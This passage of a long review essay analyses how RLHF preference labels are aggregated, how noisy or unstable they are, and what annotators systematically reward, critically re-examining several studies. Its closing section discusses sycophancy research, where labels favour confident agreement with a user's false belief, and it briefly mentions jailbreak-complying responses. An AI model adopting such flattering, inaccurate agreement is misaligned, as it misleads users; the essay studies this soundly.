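Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating also supplied about three times as many labels. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it supplied only as many labels as majority vote and erases disagreement (ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, as do ratings of 3, 3 and 3). The gain from preserving disagreement itself may therefore be closer to the difference between keeping every rating and averaging, which the researchers describe as comparable.

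Majority vote was also a weak baseline here. When three people choose 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, there is no majority, so the procedure picks one of the ratings at random. It does the same whenever there are only two raters and they disagree. This would explain why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. The result is a good reason not to use majority vote on five-point ratings from three people, but it doesn't show that majority vote performs as poorly when many people make a simple choice.

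The other main result is that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than binary ones (0.242 against 0.198). The training sets again differed in size, because the researchers made the binary labels from the five-point answers and dropped every neutral rating. A three-point version kept the neutral ratings and reduced toxicity by 0.225, so the five-point scale's reduction was only about 8% larger. Some of that gap could also come from the amount of data, since DPO needs a better and a worse response, and coarser scales produce more ties, which it can't use.

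In a final experiment, models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware improved more with DPO than with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. All these experiments used a single AI judge to measure toxicity, so a lower score doesn't show that a model serves the people whose dissenting ratings it learned from.

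### Reducing noise first

Keeping every label also keeps the errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that some answers on a subjective task are more valid than others, because labeling data always contains noise. It also argues that some differences on such tasks are not arbitrary.

If everyone prefers A but a fifth of the answers are random, B gets 10% of the choices, the same share it would get if a tenth of people preferred it. Random answers pull every result toward an even split, so the same amount of noise turns a real division of 90–10 into 82–18. A developer who preserves disagreement without first reducing noise will overestimate how divided people are.

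*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that simulated noise could harm alignment considerably and that filtering the data was the best remedy. However, the researchers knew which labels were noisy because they had added the noise. A developer who removes dissenting labels from real data also removes minority preferences. It is safer to begin with checks that don't depend on whether annotators agree with each other. Ali and colleagues, for example, dropped about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. Clearer prompts and instructions prevent other unwanted disagreement.

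### One divided group under different rules

Some disagreement will remain, so the developer needs a rule for combining conflicting labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The others may be able to afford college only if they learn about the grant.

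Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B includes it. Most users (60%) mildly prefer A, rating it 7 out of 10 and B 6. The other 40% strongly prefer B, rating it 9 and A 3.

| Rule | What enters training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins | A, as if everyone preferred it |
| Soft label | A wins with probability 0.6 | A leads by 0.41 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 60 wins for A, 40 for B | A leads by 0.41 |
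| The same, with strong preferences weighted three times as much | 60 for A, 120 for B | B leads by 0.69 |
| Average rating | 5.4 for A, 7.2 for B | B leads by 1.8 rating points |
| Separate models for each group | Each group's own choices | A for one group, B for the other |

A soft label replaces the winner with the share of people who chose it. If $q$ is the share who chose A and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss is

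$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, training on the share $q = 0.6$ as a soft label gives a best-fitting reward gap of $\ln(q/(1-q)) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Pooled training treats each person's choice as a separate example, and its average loss over the 60 choices of A and 40 of B equals the soft-label loss. The two methods therefore give identical results when every pair has the same number of annotators.

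Both rules preserve the 60–40 split in the reward model, but the finished chatbot may not. Under the usual penalized objective, the ideal model multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. Best-of-n sampling always picks A over B when both are among the samples.

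Averaging and weighting both take into account how strongly people feel, so both favor B. They rely on a point on one person's scale meaning the same as a point on another's. They also give people a reason to exaggerate, since anyone can gain influence by calling a mild preference strong.

Separate models give each group what it wants if the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to. It could ask a student about family income, but for many preferences there is no simple question to ask. People within groups like those in Ali and colleagues' study also disagree with each other, and each model has less data to learn from.

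Developers can want a model to handle disagreement in different ways. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model could describe the range of views people hold, answer from a perspective the user has chosen, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. A developer who checks the third approach only against the overall average can miss errors about particular groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favor a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people favor it.

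### Why pooled training acts like a Borda count

With two responses, pooled Bradley–Terry training favors the one that most people prefer. With three or more, it can favor a response that loses to another by majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. In their version, the count is a response's average win rate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

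Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices in which $a$ beats $b$. At the best-fitting scores, the model predicts each response's observed average win rate exactly. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the observed average win rates.

The college example could include a third response, C, which is a rambling version of B that gets the grant's deadline wrong. From best to worst, high-income users would rank the responses A, B, C. Low-income users would rank them B, C, A, because even a muddled mention of the grant is useful to them.

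| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. (The table leaves out each response's comparison with itself, but this doesn't change the order.) B's best-fitting score is about 0.3 higher than A's, which implies that only 42% of people would pick A over B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) highlights this weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

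Pooled training had no information about how much each group had at stake, though the result may seem fair because the low-income users had more. B won because C was a worse version of it that everyone ranked below it. If C had been a worse version of A, it would have strengthened A. A developer's choice of which responses to sample can therefore decide which group's preference wins.

Annotators who understood this could also manipulate the outcome. If the high-income users falsely ranked C above B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

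The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. In practice, a prompt usually has only a few responses, the reward model generalizes between similar ones, and the responses change as the language model trains, so the exact ranking may differ from a Borda count. Pooling labels still settles disagreements between annotators, even if the developer never chose a method for doing so.

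Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. In this example, it includes income. It also includes the question that annotators answered. Anthropic's data combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, so training on both without labeling which is which introduces disagreement that the developer created. To address hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, an approach that Zhang and colleagues later adapted. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favor responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

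### When several responses are acceptable

Comparisons can also create disagreement between people who would be happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, without having to choose between them. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two people approved of each of two or more responses, so picking a single winner would discard at least one response that most of the people judging it found acceptable.

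One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, formed in 1963. Someone from Sabah and someone from the peninsula could have good reasons to prefer different dates, and each could still accept the other's answer.

Chua and colleagues take the 79% as evidence that Malaysians' different cultural and historical perspectives support different answers. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants approved responses, and it would be about the same if culture had no effect. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives.

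The study supports asking annotators whether each option is acceptable before asking which they prefer. If most people accept both dates, a developer can train the model to mention both, or to choose one according to context. The developer needs to handle a pair differently if each half of the group finds the other half's choice unacceptable.

### Extension, evidence or authority

Developers can correct disagreement between annotators, measure it, or let the annotators' judgments decide the outcome, and the right choice depends on why they consulted the annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or a community's views. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the population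 it affects.

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People likely to judge as the designer would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
| A suitable question | Does this fit company policy? | Is this claim true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
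| How to check the labels | Against the designer's labels, or by agreement | By agreement | Not by agreement | Not by agreement |
| How to combine them | A single verdict | Usually a single verdict | The share giving each answer | By a procedure that people can accept as fair |

A single verdict makes sense for facts because independent errors tend to cancel out. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. The gain shrinks or disappears when annotators share errors, for example because they all saw the same mistaken AI suggestion. When the developer wants to measure a community's views, a majority verdict discards the range of opinion, and a high kappa may just mean that the annotators were too alike.

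The authority role is the most controversial, since the company recruits the annotators, writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that organizations can give up some of their power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. A representative group of annotators, though not a single annotator, can acquire authority if the company agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne notes that companies rarely agree to this explicitly, so few existing datasets clearly come from annotators who had this authority.

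Even a legitimate panel needs a rule for combining its votes. The usual starting point is majority rule, which can be defended on the grounds that people who lose one vote can win others. This defense is weak when the same minority keeps losing, as low-income students might if high-income users outvoted them on every question about money. Coyne allows that some groups' votes may need extra weight when annotators serve as evidence or as an authority, but not when they serve as an extension of the designer's judgment.

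One task can mix these roles, and Coyne recommends dividing it into separate questions, each with a procedure that suits it. For the chicken dinner, experienced cooks could check whether the recipe works in the stated time, and trained contractors could check it against the company's rule on recommending alcohol. A representative panel could decide whether the model should bring up chickpeas without being asked.

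## Whether a label reflects a stable preference

Every rule for combining labels rests on the assumption that each label records a preference of the annotator. In the PRISM study, one participant scored the same model reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to argue that some labels record no preference.

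### The argument, premise by premise

RLHF treats a label as a measurement of the annotator's preference. This works only if the annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and combining labels from people who disagree recovers what they want. Research on disagreement has mostly been about how to combine labels. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the preference exists and whether the task captures it.

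The paper's next premise comes from survey research. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes dramatically. The problem is common with abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, and developers increasingly ask annotators such questions, including whether a response is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Some labels will then contain no information about what annotators value, and no way of combining labels can recover it. The paper concludes that developers should check what their labels measure before, or at least while, they improve the methods for learning from them.

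The argument is weakest where it applies findings from surveys to annotation. A survey respondent has to produce a view on a tax policy from memory, while an annotator has both texts on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. Experiments on annotators are therefore needed to estimate how many labels record no preference.

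### Four things a label can record

| Kind of response | What lies behind the label | Example from PRISM | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | An accurate answer about burying a geocache (a box hidden for a treasure hunt), scored 89 and 15 | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
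| Measurement artifact | A misunderstanding or misuse of the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Train on the label |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their answers correlated so weakly over time that many people seemed to have no stable attitude to report.

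The idea that preferences are constructed comes from psychology. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people work out a preference when asked for one, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have, and that the way of asking affects the result. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had described a sign of this in 1971, the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. If people had a fixed value for each gamble, choosing and pricing would rank the gambles in the same order. So when Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reversed 12% of their verdicts between ratings and comparisons, they may not have been careless in either task.

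A constructed preference still carries information. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably train on it. They want to separate it from non-attitudes and from answers that change with a prompt's wording or a response's position on the screen, which a model shouldn't learn. They expect a genuine preference to stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, to fit the person's related attitudes, and to predict their behavior.

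### Four tests of consistency

The paper proposes four tests. A developer can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two responses, or ask about different items that involve the same value. For the repeat test with two possible answers, annotator $a$'s consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same answer:

$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

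$X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,c)$ is the annotator's answer to item $x$ on occasion $c$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. On a 100-point scale, scores within about 15 points of each other count as a match. The rewording and order tests use the same formula, with two wordings or two orders in place of two occasions. The test across related items uses a correlation instead.

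An annotator who chooses at random gives matching answers half the time, so a result near 0.5 suggests that the annotator has no preferences on these items. Results between 0.5 and 1 are harder to interpret because different kinds of annotators can produce the same result. Someone who picks A with probability $q$ each time gives matching answers with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 0.625 if they lean 75 to 25 on every pair. Someone who has firm preferences on a quarter of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest also matches at a rate of $0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625$. The first annotator has a weak but usable preference on every pair, while the second has no preference on most of them. Telling them apart requires showing each pair more than twice, because the second annotator's answers would never change on some pairs.

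If each annotator interprets "helpful" consistently but differently from the others, none of the four tests can detect the difference. Detecting it requires interviews or statistical checks on whether groups with similar views answer an item differently.

The repeat test is cheap, adding $250 to a $5,000 budget in the paper's example, where 5% of 10,000 labels are repeated at $0.50 each. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, so that annotators don't just remember their answer, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to identify only the worst annotators, since a consistency of 70% measured on 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 points. The 500 repeats pooled across the project would measure overall consistency to within about 4 points.

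### Repeated scores in PRISM

Few preference datasets repeat items on purpose, but PRISM contains accidental repeats. A search found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more, which was the threshold for calling a pair inconsistent.

That figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant gave different scores to different responses, as the task asked. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the earlier figure. It also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is close to the robustness check's result but far from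 the earlier figure.

The strictest filter, which also required the same model, left 44 pairs whose scores differed by 35 points on average. The team selected these pairs because their scores differed, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common such differences are. That would also require knowing how many exact repeats got similar scores.

In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have given the scores at the same time. Kirk and colleagues report that after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model together. The filters require only the same person, prompt, response and model, so two identical responses on one screen would count as a repeat. The greeting's three scores must have come from at least two screens, but other pairs may have come from one. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the paper prints include a score of exactly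 50, which a slider would record if it started in the middle and the participant didn't move it.

An annotator who labels the same response on separate occasions may see it beside different text each time. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could seem weak beside a warmer greeting and perfect beside an error message. Bansal and colleagues' work with a hybrid format suggests that ratings can change when another response is in view.

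The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or creative content. This pattern was largely built in, because they chose the category by asking themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, yet they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

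### Rewording requests in PluriHarms

The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various *prompts* were on a scale from 0 to 100. These are judgments of risk and don't show which of two responses anyone would prefer. The team found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, and considered three of them equivalent in meaning:

| Subject of the two prompts | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Difference between the average ratings |
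|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 0.0 |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22% | 1.1 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 14.9 |

One person in PluriHarms rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0. The paper attributes the difference to wording, but a single researcher judged the prompts equivalent. One prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably find the first more alarming. PluriHarms also never repeats a prompt verbatim, so it can't show how much a person's rating would change if they saw the same wording twice.

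In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one version more harmful than the other. About 8% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One person rated a request about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version of it at 6.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues scored the PluriHarms annotators with a different measure. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. The half with the lower ratios, whom the team considered more consistent, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

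The ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose five prompts about animals range from keeping a cat indoors to torturing one. Someone who rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100 is making careful distinctions, but will tend to have a higher ratio than someone who rates all five at 90. Rating everything within a theme as severe lowers the ratio and raises the average rating, which could explain why "consistent" annotators were stricter even if non-attitudes played no part.

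The 13 points is the difference between the two halves of the annotators, although the abstract presents it as the shift that filtering causes. Keeping only the stricter half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent annotators reached a different majority on 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent annotators did so on 11. If the 18.6% covers all 28 changes, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Keeping a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts on closely divided prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many. It also leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

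### Choices that change behind the annotator's back

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators more directly, with a trick that psychologists first used on choices between photographs of faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's comparison data. After some of the choices, workers saw the response they had selected on a new page and were asked why it was better. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the response they had rejected.

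One worker compared two answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker picked the one explaining that people associated the planet Venus with the Devil. The worker then saw the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. AI raters, with some manual checking, sorted the written reasons by which response they drew on:

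| What the written reason drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The response the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the worker had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. People who don't object to a swap may still have had a real preference, because objecting also takes memory and a willingness to speak up. Someone can choose a response for a good reason, forget its exact words and trust that the page shows the right one. In 69 cases, workers described the response they had chosen while looking at the other one, so they clearly remembered something about it. Nine workers who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward, and a paid worker may see little point in objecting during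 the task. Some swaps may also have been hard to spot, because the selection rule allowed pairs of responses that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters.

These points don't show that the choices were stable either, since someone who picked at random could still remember what they picked. To test stability, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again later and see whether they made the same choices. The paper leaves this test for future work.

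Annotation software normally saves the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps the responses afterward, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for labels. The experiment is more worrying for developers who collect written reasons after the choice.

Wu also told AI judges, calmly and falsely, that they had picked the other response. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this 1.5% of the time when its original reasoning was still in the conversation, and 52% of the time when it had given only its choice. Whether a judge objects can therefore depend heavily on whether it has its earlier reasoning to check against, regardless of which response it originally preferred.

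### What random errors do to a reward model

Suppose that some labels are simply wrong. If a person prefers A to B with probability $p$, and each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$ for reasons unrelated to the responses, the data will show A winning with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

The first term covers wins for A that survive, and the second covers wins for B that flip. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

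$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If 20% of labels flip, a preference of 0.80 for A becomes $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. A is still preferred, but the distance from an even split shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. In general, flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies this distance by $1-2\varepsilon$. This factor is positive when fewer than half of the labels flip, so every preference keeps its direction. If exactly half flip, every preference becomes an even split, and if more than half flip, preferences reverse.

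If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a preference of 0.80 becomes 0.68, and the Bradley–Terry score gap shrinks from $\ln(0.80/0.20)$, or 1.39, to $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75. Strong preferences lose a larger share of their gap. A preference of 0.99 becomes 0.794 and its gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35, while a preference of 0.55 becomes 0.53 and its gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Strong preferences therefore look mild, which matters most for PPO.

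A developer can recover the preference order only with enough labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, distinguishing a close preference from an even split takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 6.25 times as many with 30%.

Wu flipped random labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the results. For the smaller of two models, accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. The score gaps shrank much faster than accuracy, halving at 16% flips in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. The formula explains why accuracy, which depends only on order, is so insensitive. It also implies that score gaps should halve by 25% flips at the latest, so it doesn't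 fully account for the larger model. (A single pass of training may not reach the best-fitting scores.)

The damage carried over to best-of-n. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses, used each reward model to select one, and scored the selections with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Selecting from 64 responses raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model had also been trained on unflipped labels, and by about zero when half of its labels had been flipped. The damaged models' own scores kept rising as the number of samples grew. This would happen even if the scores were random numbers, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores would therefore see steady improvement even when the responses are not getting better.

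### Errors on close pairs

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Real mistakes probably concentrate on close pairs, where a small distraction can change the choice. If 30% of labels flip at random, each preference keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its original distance from an even split. If the same number of flips instead cover every label in one group of pairs, every preference in that group reverses, and collecting more labels with the same errors only trains the reward model to predict the wrong answer with more confidence.

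Wu compared the two situations by flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the 30% with the largest gaps, or a random 30%. The smaller reward model then disagreed with one trained on the original labels on this share of test pairs:

| Labels flipped | Test pairs with a different verdict |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest gaps | 23% |
| The 30% with the smallest gaps | 40% |
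| Random 50% | 44% |

Wu explains the greater harm from wrong labels on close pairs by arguing that these pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Once the model scores one response 3 points above the other, a correct label has a gradient of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an even pair. Wrong labels on clear pairs still produce the largest gradients, because the logistic loss reacts most strongly when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Redundancy may also matter. If a clear pair sets a useful answer against a rude refusal, thousands of other pairs might show the same preference, so their correct labels can outweigh the wrong one. Which of two decent explanations is easier to follow is a finer distinction that appears mainly in close pairs, and if those labels are all wrong, the model has no correct examples to learn it from. The experiment doesn't separate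 Wu's explanation from redundancy. Errors on close pairs also hurt best-of-n selection, since the top few of 64 responses are likely to be close in quality.

Flipping the label on every close pair is an extreme test. An annotator who has no preference between two responses will pick each about half the time. These labels are uninformative, but they don't train the model toward the reverse of what people want. Most labels on close pairs would be wrong only if annotators shared a habit, such as always defaulting to the longer response.

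### Noise models and inattention

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statistics can already handle unreliable annotators. A developer can add a reliability $\alpha_a$ for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_a(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_a\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)$$

When $\alpha_a$ is zero, the model treats the person's answers as coin tosses and learns nothing from them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but object that a single scale of noisiness doesn't separate labels with no preference behind them, which should be discarded, from labels that depend on the wording, which call for a better question. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms leaned toward lenient verdicts, which symmetric noise wouldn't produce. Their ratio is poor evidence for that claim, because making distinctions within a theme can raise the ratio.

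Their data support a better objection: one reliability score per annotator would miss much of the variation in the ratio. The ratio depended more on the theme than on the person, and annotators' backgrounds explained almost none of its variation. A richer model could give each annotator a reliability for each theme, but a dataset with one label per pair often contains too little information to estimate all those numbers. Repeating items would provide that information. Developers who model reliability statistically therefore still need consistency tests, but they can use the results in the model instead of only deleting labels.

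Inattention could also explain the inconsistent scores. PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task and scored about 46 responses each, so some probably stopped reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content. But someone can pass a check and still skim a greeting, and inattention could vary with the content too, since people are likely to skim dull items more. An experiment could distinguish inattention from a lack of preference by giving some annotators fewer items and more time. If their repeated scores for greetings became consistent, inattention was the problem, but if the scores stayed erratic, the annotators probably had no preference to report.

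### Stable averages from unstable answers

Many developers use only the average of people's labels, so they don't need each person to be consistent. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, had twelve students and researchers compare versions of a chatbot response that placed the same advertisement first, early, late or at the end. The study covered 258 conversations, with the advertisement marked as sponsored in one condition and unmarked in the other. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for ties and presentation order, so that a habit of favoring the version shown first wouldn't distort the results.

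To check reliability, they randomly split the conversations into two halves, estimated how much people liked each position in each half, and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of four scores. They then used a standard correction, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, to estimate the reliability of the full dataset. Averaged over 100 splits, reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship label and 0.966 without it.

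On average, people liked the advertisement best late in the response when it had no label (a score of 0.352, where 0.25 would mean no preference between positions) and at the end when it had one (0.364). They liked it least at the beginning in both conditions.

Individual answers could be far less reliable than this, because each position appears in 774 comparisons per condition. The general version of the correction gives the reliability of an average of $k$ judgments as $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single judgment. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, the average of 774 judgments would still have a reliability of 0.98. Nobody in the study judged the same item twice, so the reliability of individual answers is unknown. Each answer could be the first version, the second or a tie, and the best AI judge, which Ai and colleagues had trained on the human labels, correctly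 predicted only 51% of new answers with the sponsorship label and 56% without it. The split divided conversations, not annotators, so it shows that the average of these 12 annotators is stable but not that another 12 would agree with them.

Stable averages are enough to decide where to place an advertisement, but they are less useful to a developer who wants a model to adapt to each user, or who has one label for each of thousands of unrelated prompts.

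Averaging also removes errors only when they cancel out. On the security-research prompts in PluriHarms, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the increases and decreases roughly balanced, so the average hardly moved. On the reactor prompts, more people changed their ratings in the same direction, and the averages ended up 15 points apart. If the wording caused that difference, adding annotators would not remove it, but would only make the estimate of it more precise.

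## What people systematically reward

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the oak in their garden must be safe because lightning hit it last year and never strikes the same place twice. One response agrees, confidently and at length, with a heading and bullet points. Another says in two plain sentences that lightning often hits the same tall object again. If every annotator picked the first response, and picked it again a month later, their labels would pass any test of agreement or stability, but a model trained on them would learn to give bad advice.

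The two responses in a comparison differ in length, formatting, confidence, agreement with the user and accuracy, so a single comparison can't show which difference determined the labeler's choice. To find out, analysts need either many comparisons or ones designed to separate these differences.

### Regression and controlled edits

With a large number of comparisons, an analyst can label each pair for the features in question and fit a regression. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparison data. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. For each feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. The team then fitted a weight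 $\alpha_i$ for each feature:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

A response with one feature weighted 0.24 has a 56% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal response, and a response with two such features has a 62% chance. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

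A regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. If longer responses usually contain more facts, and nobody has labeled the facts, length will seem to matter more than it does. A controlled edit avoids this by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same, as Tripathi and colleagues tried to do when they rewrote losing responses in a wordier or more assertive style. Changing only one feature is hard in practice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models sound cautious, but the instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the main analysis had to leave the refusals out.

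Both methods also find only what someone thought to look for.

### Discovering features automatically

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, let the features come from the data. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the team subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, using about four for each pair.
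2. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps it only if the results correlate with the feature.
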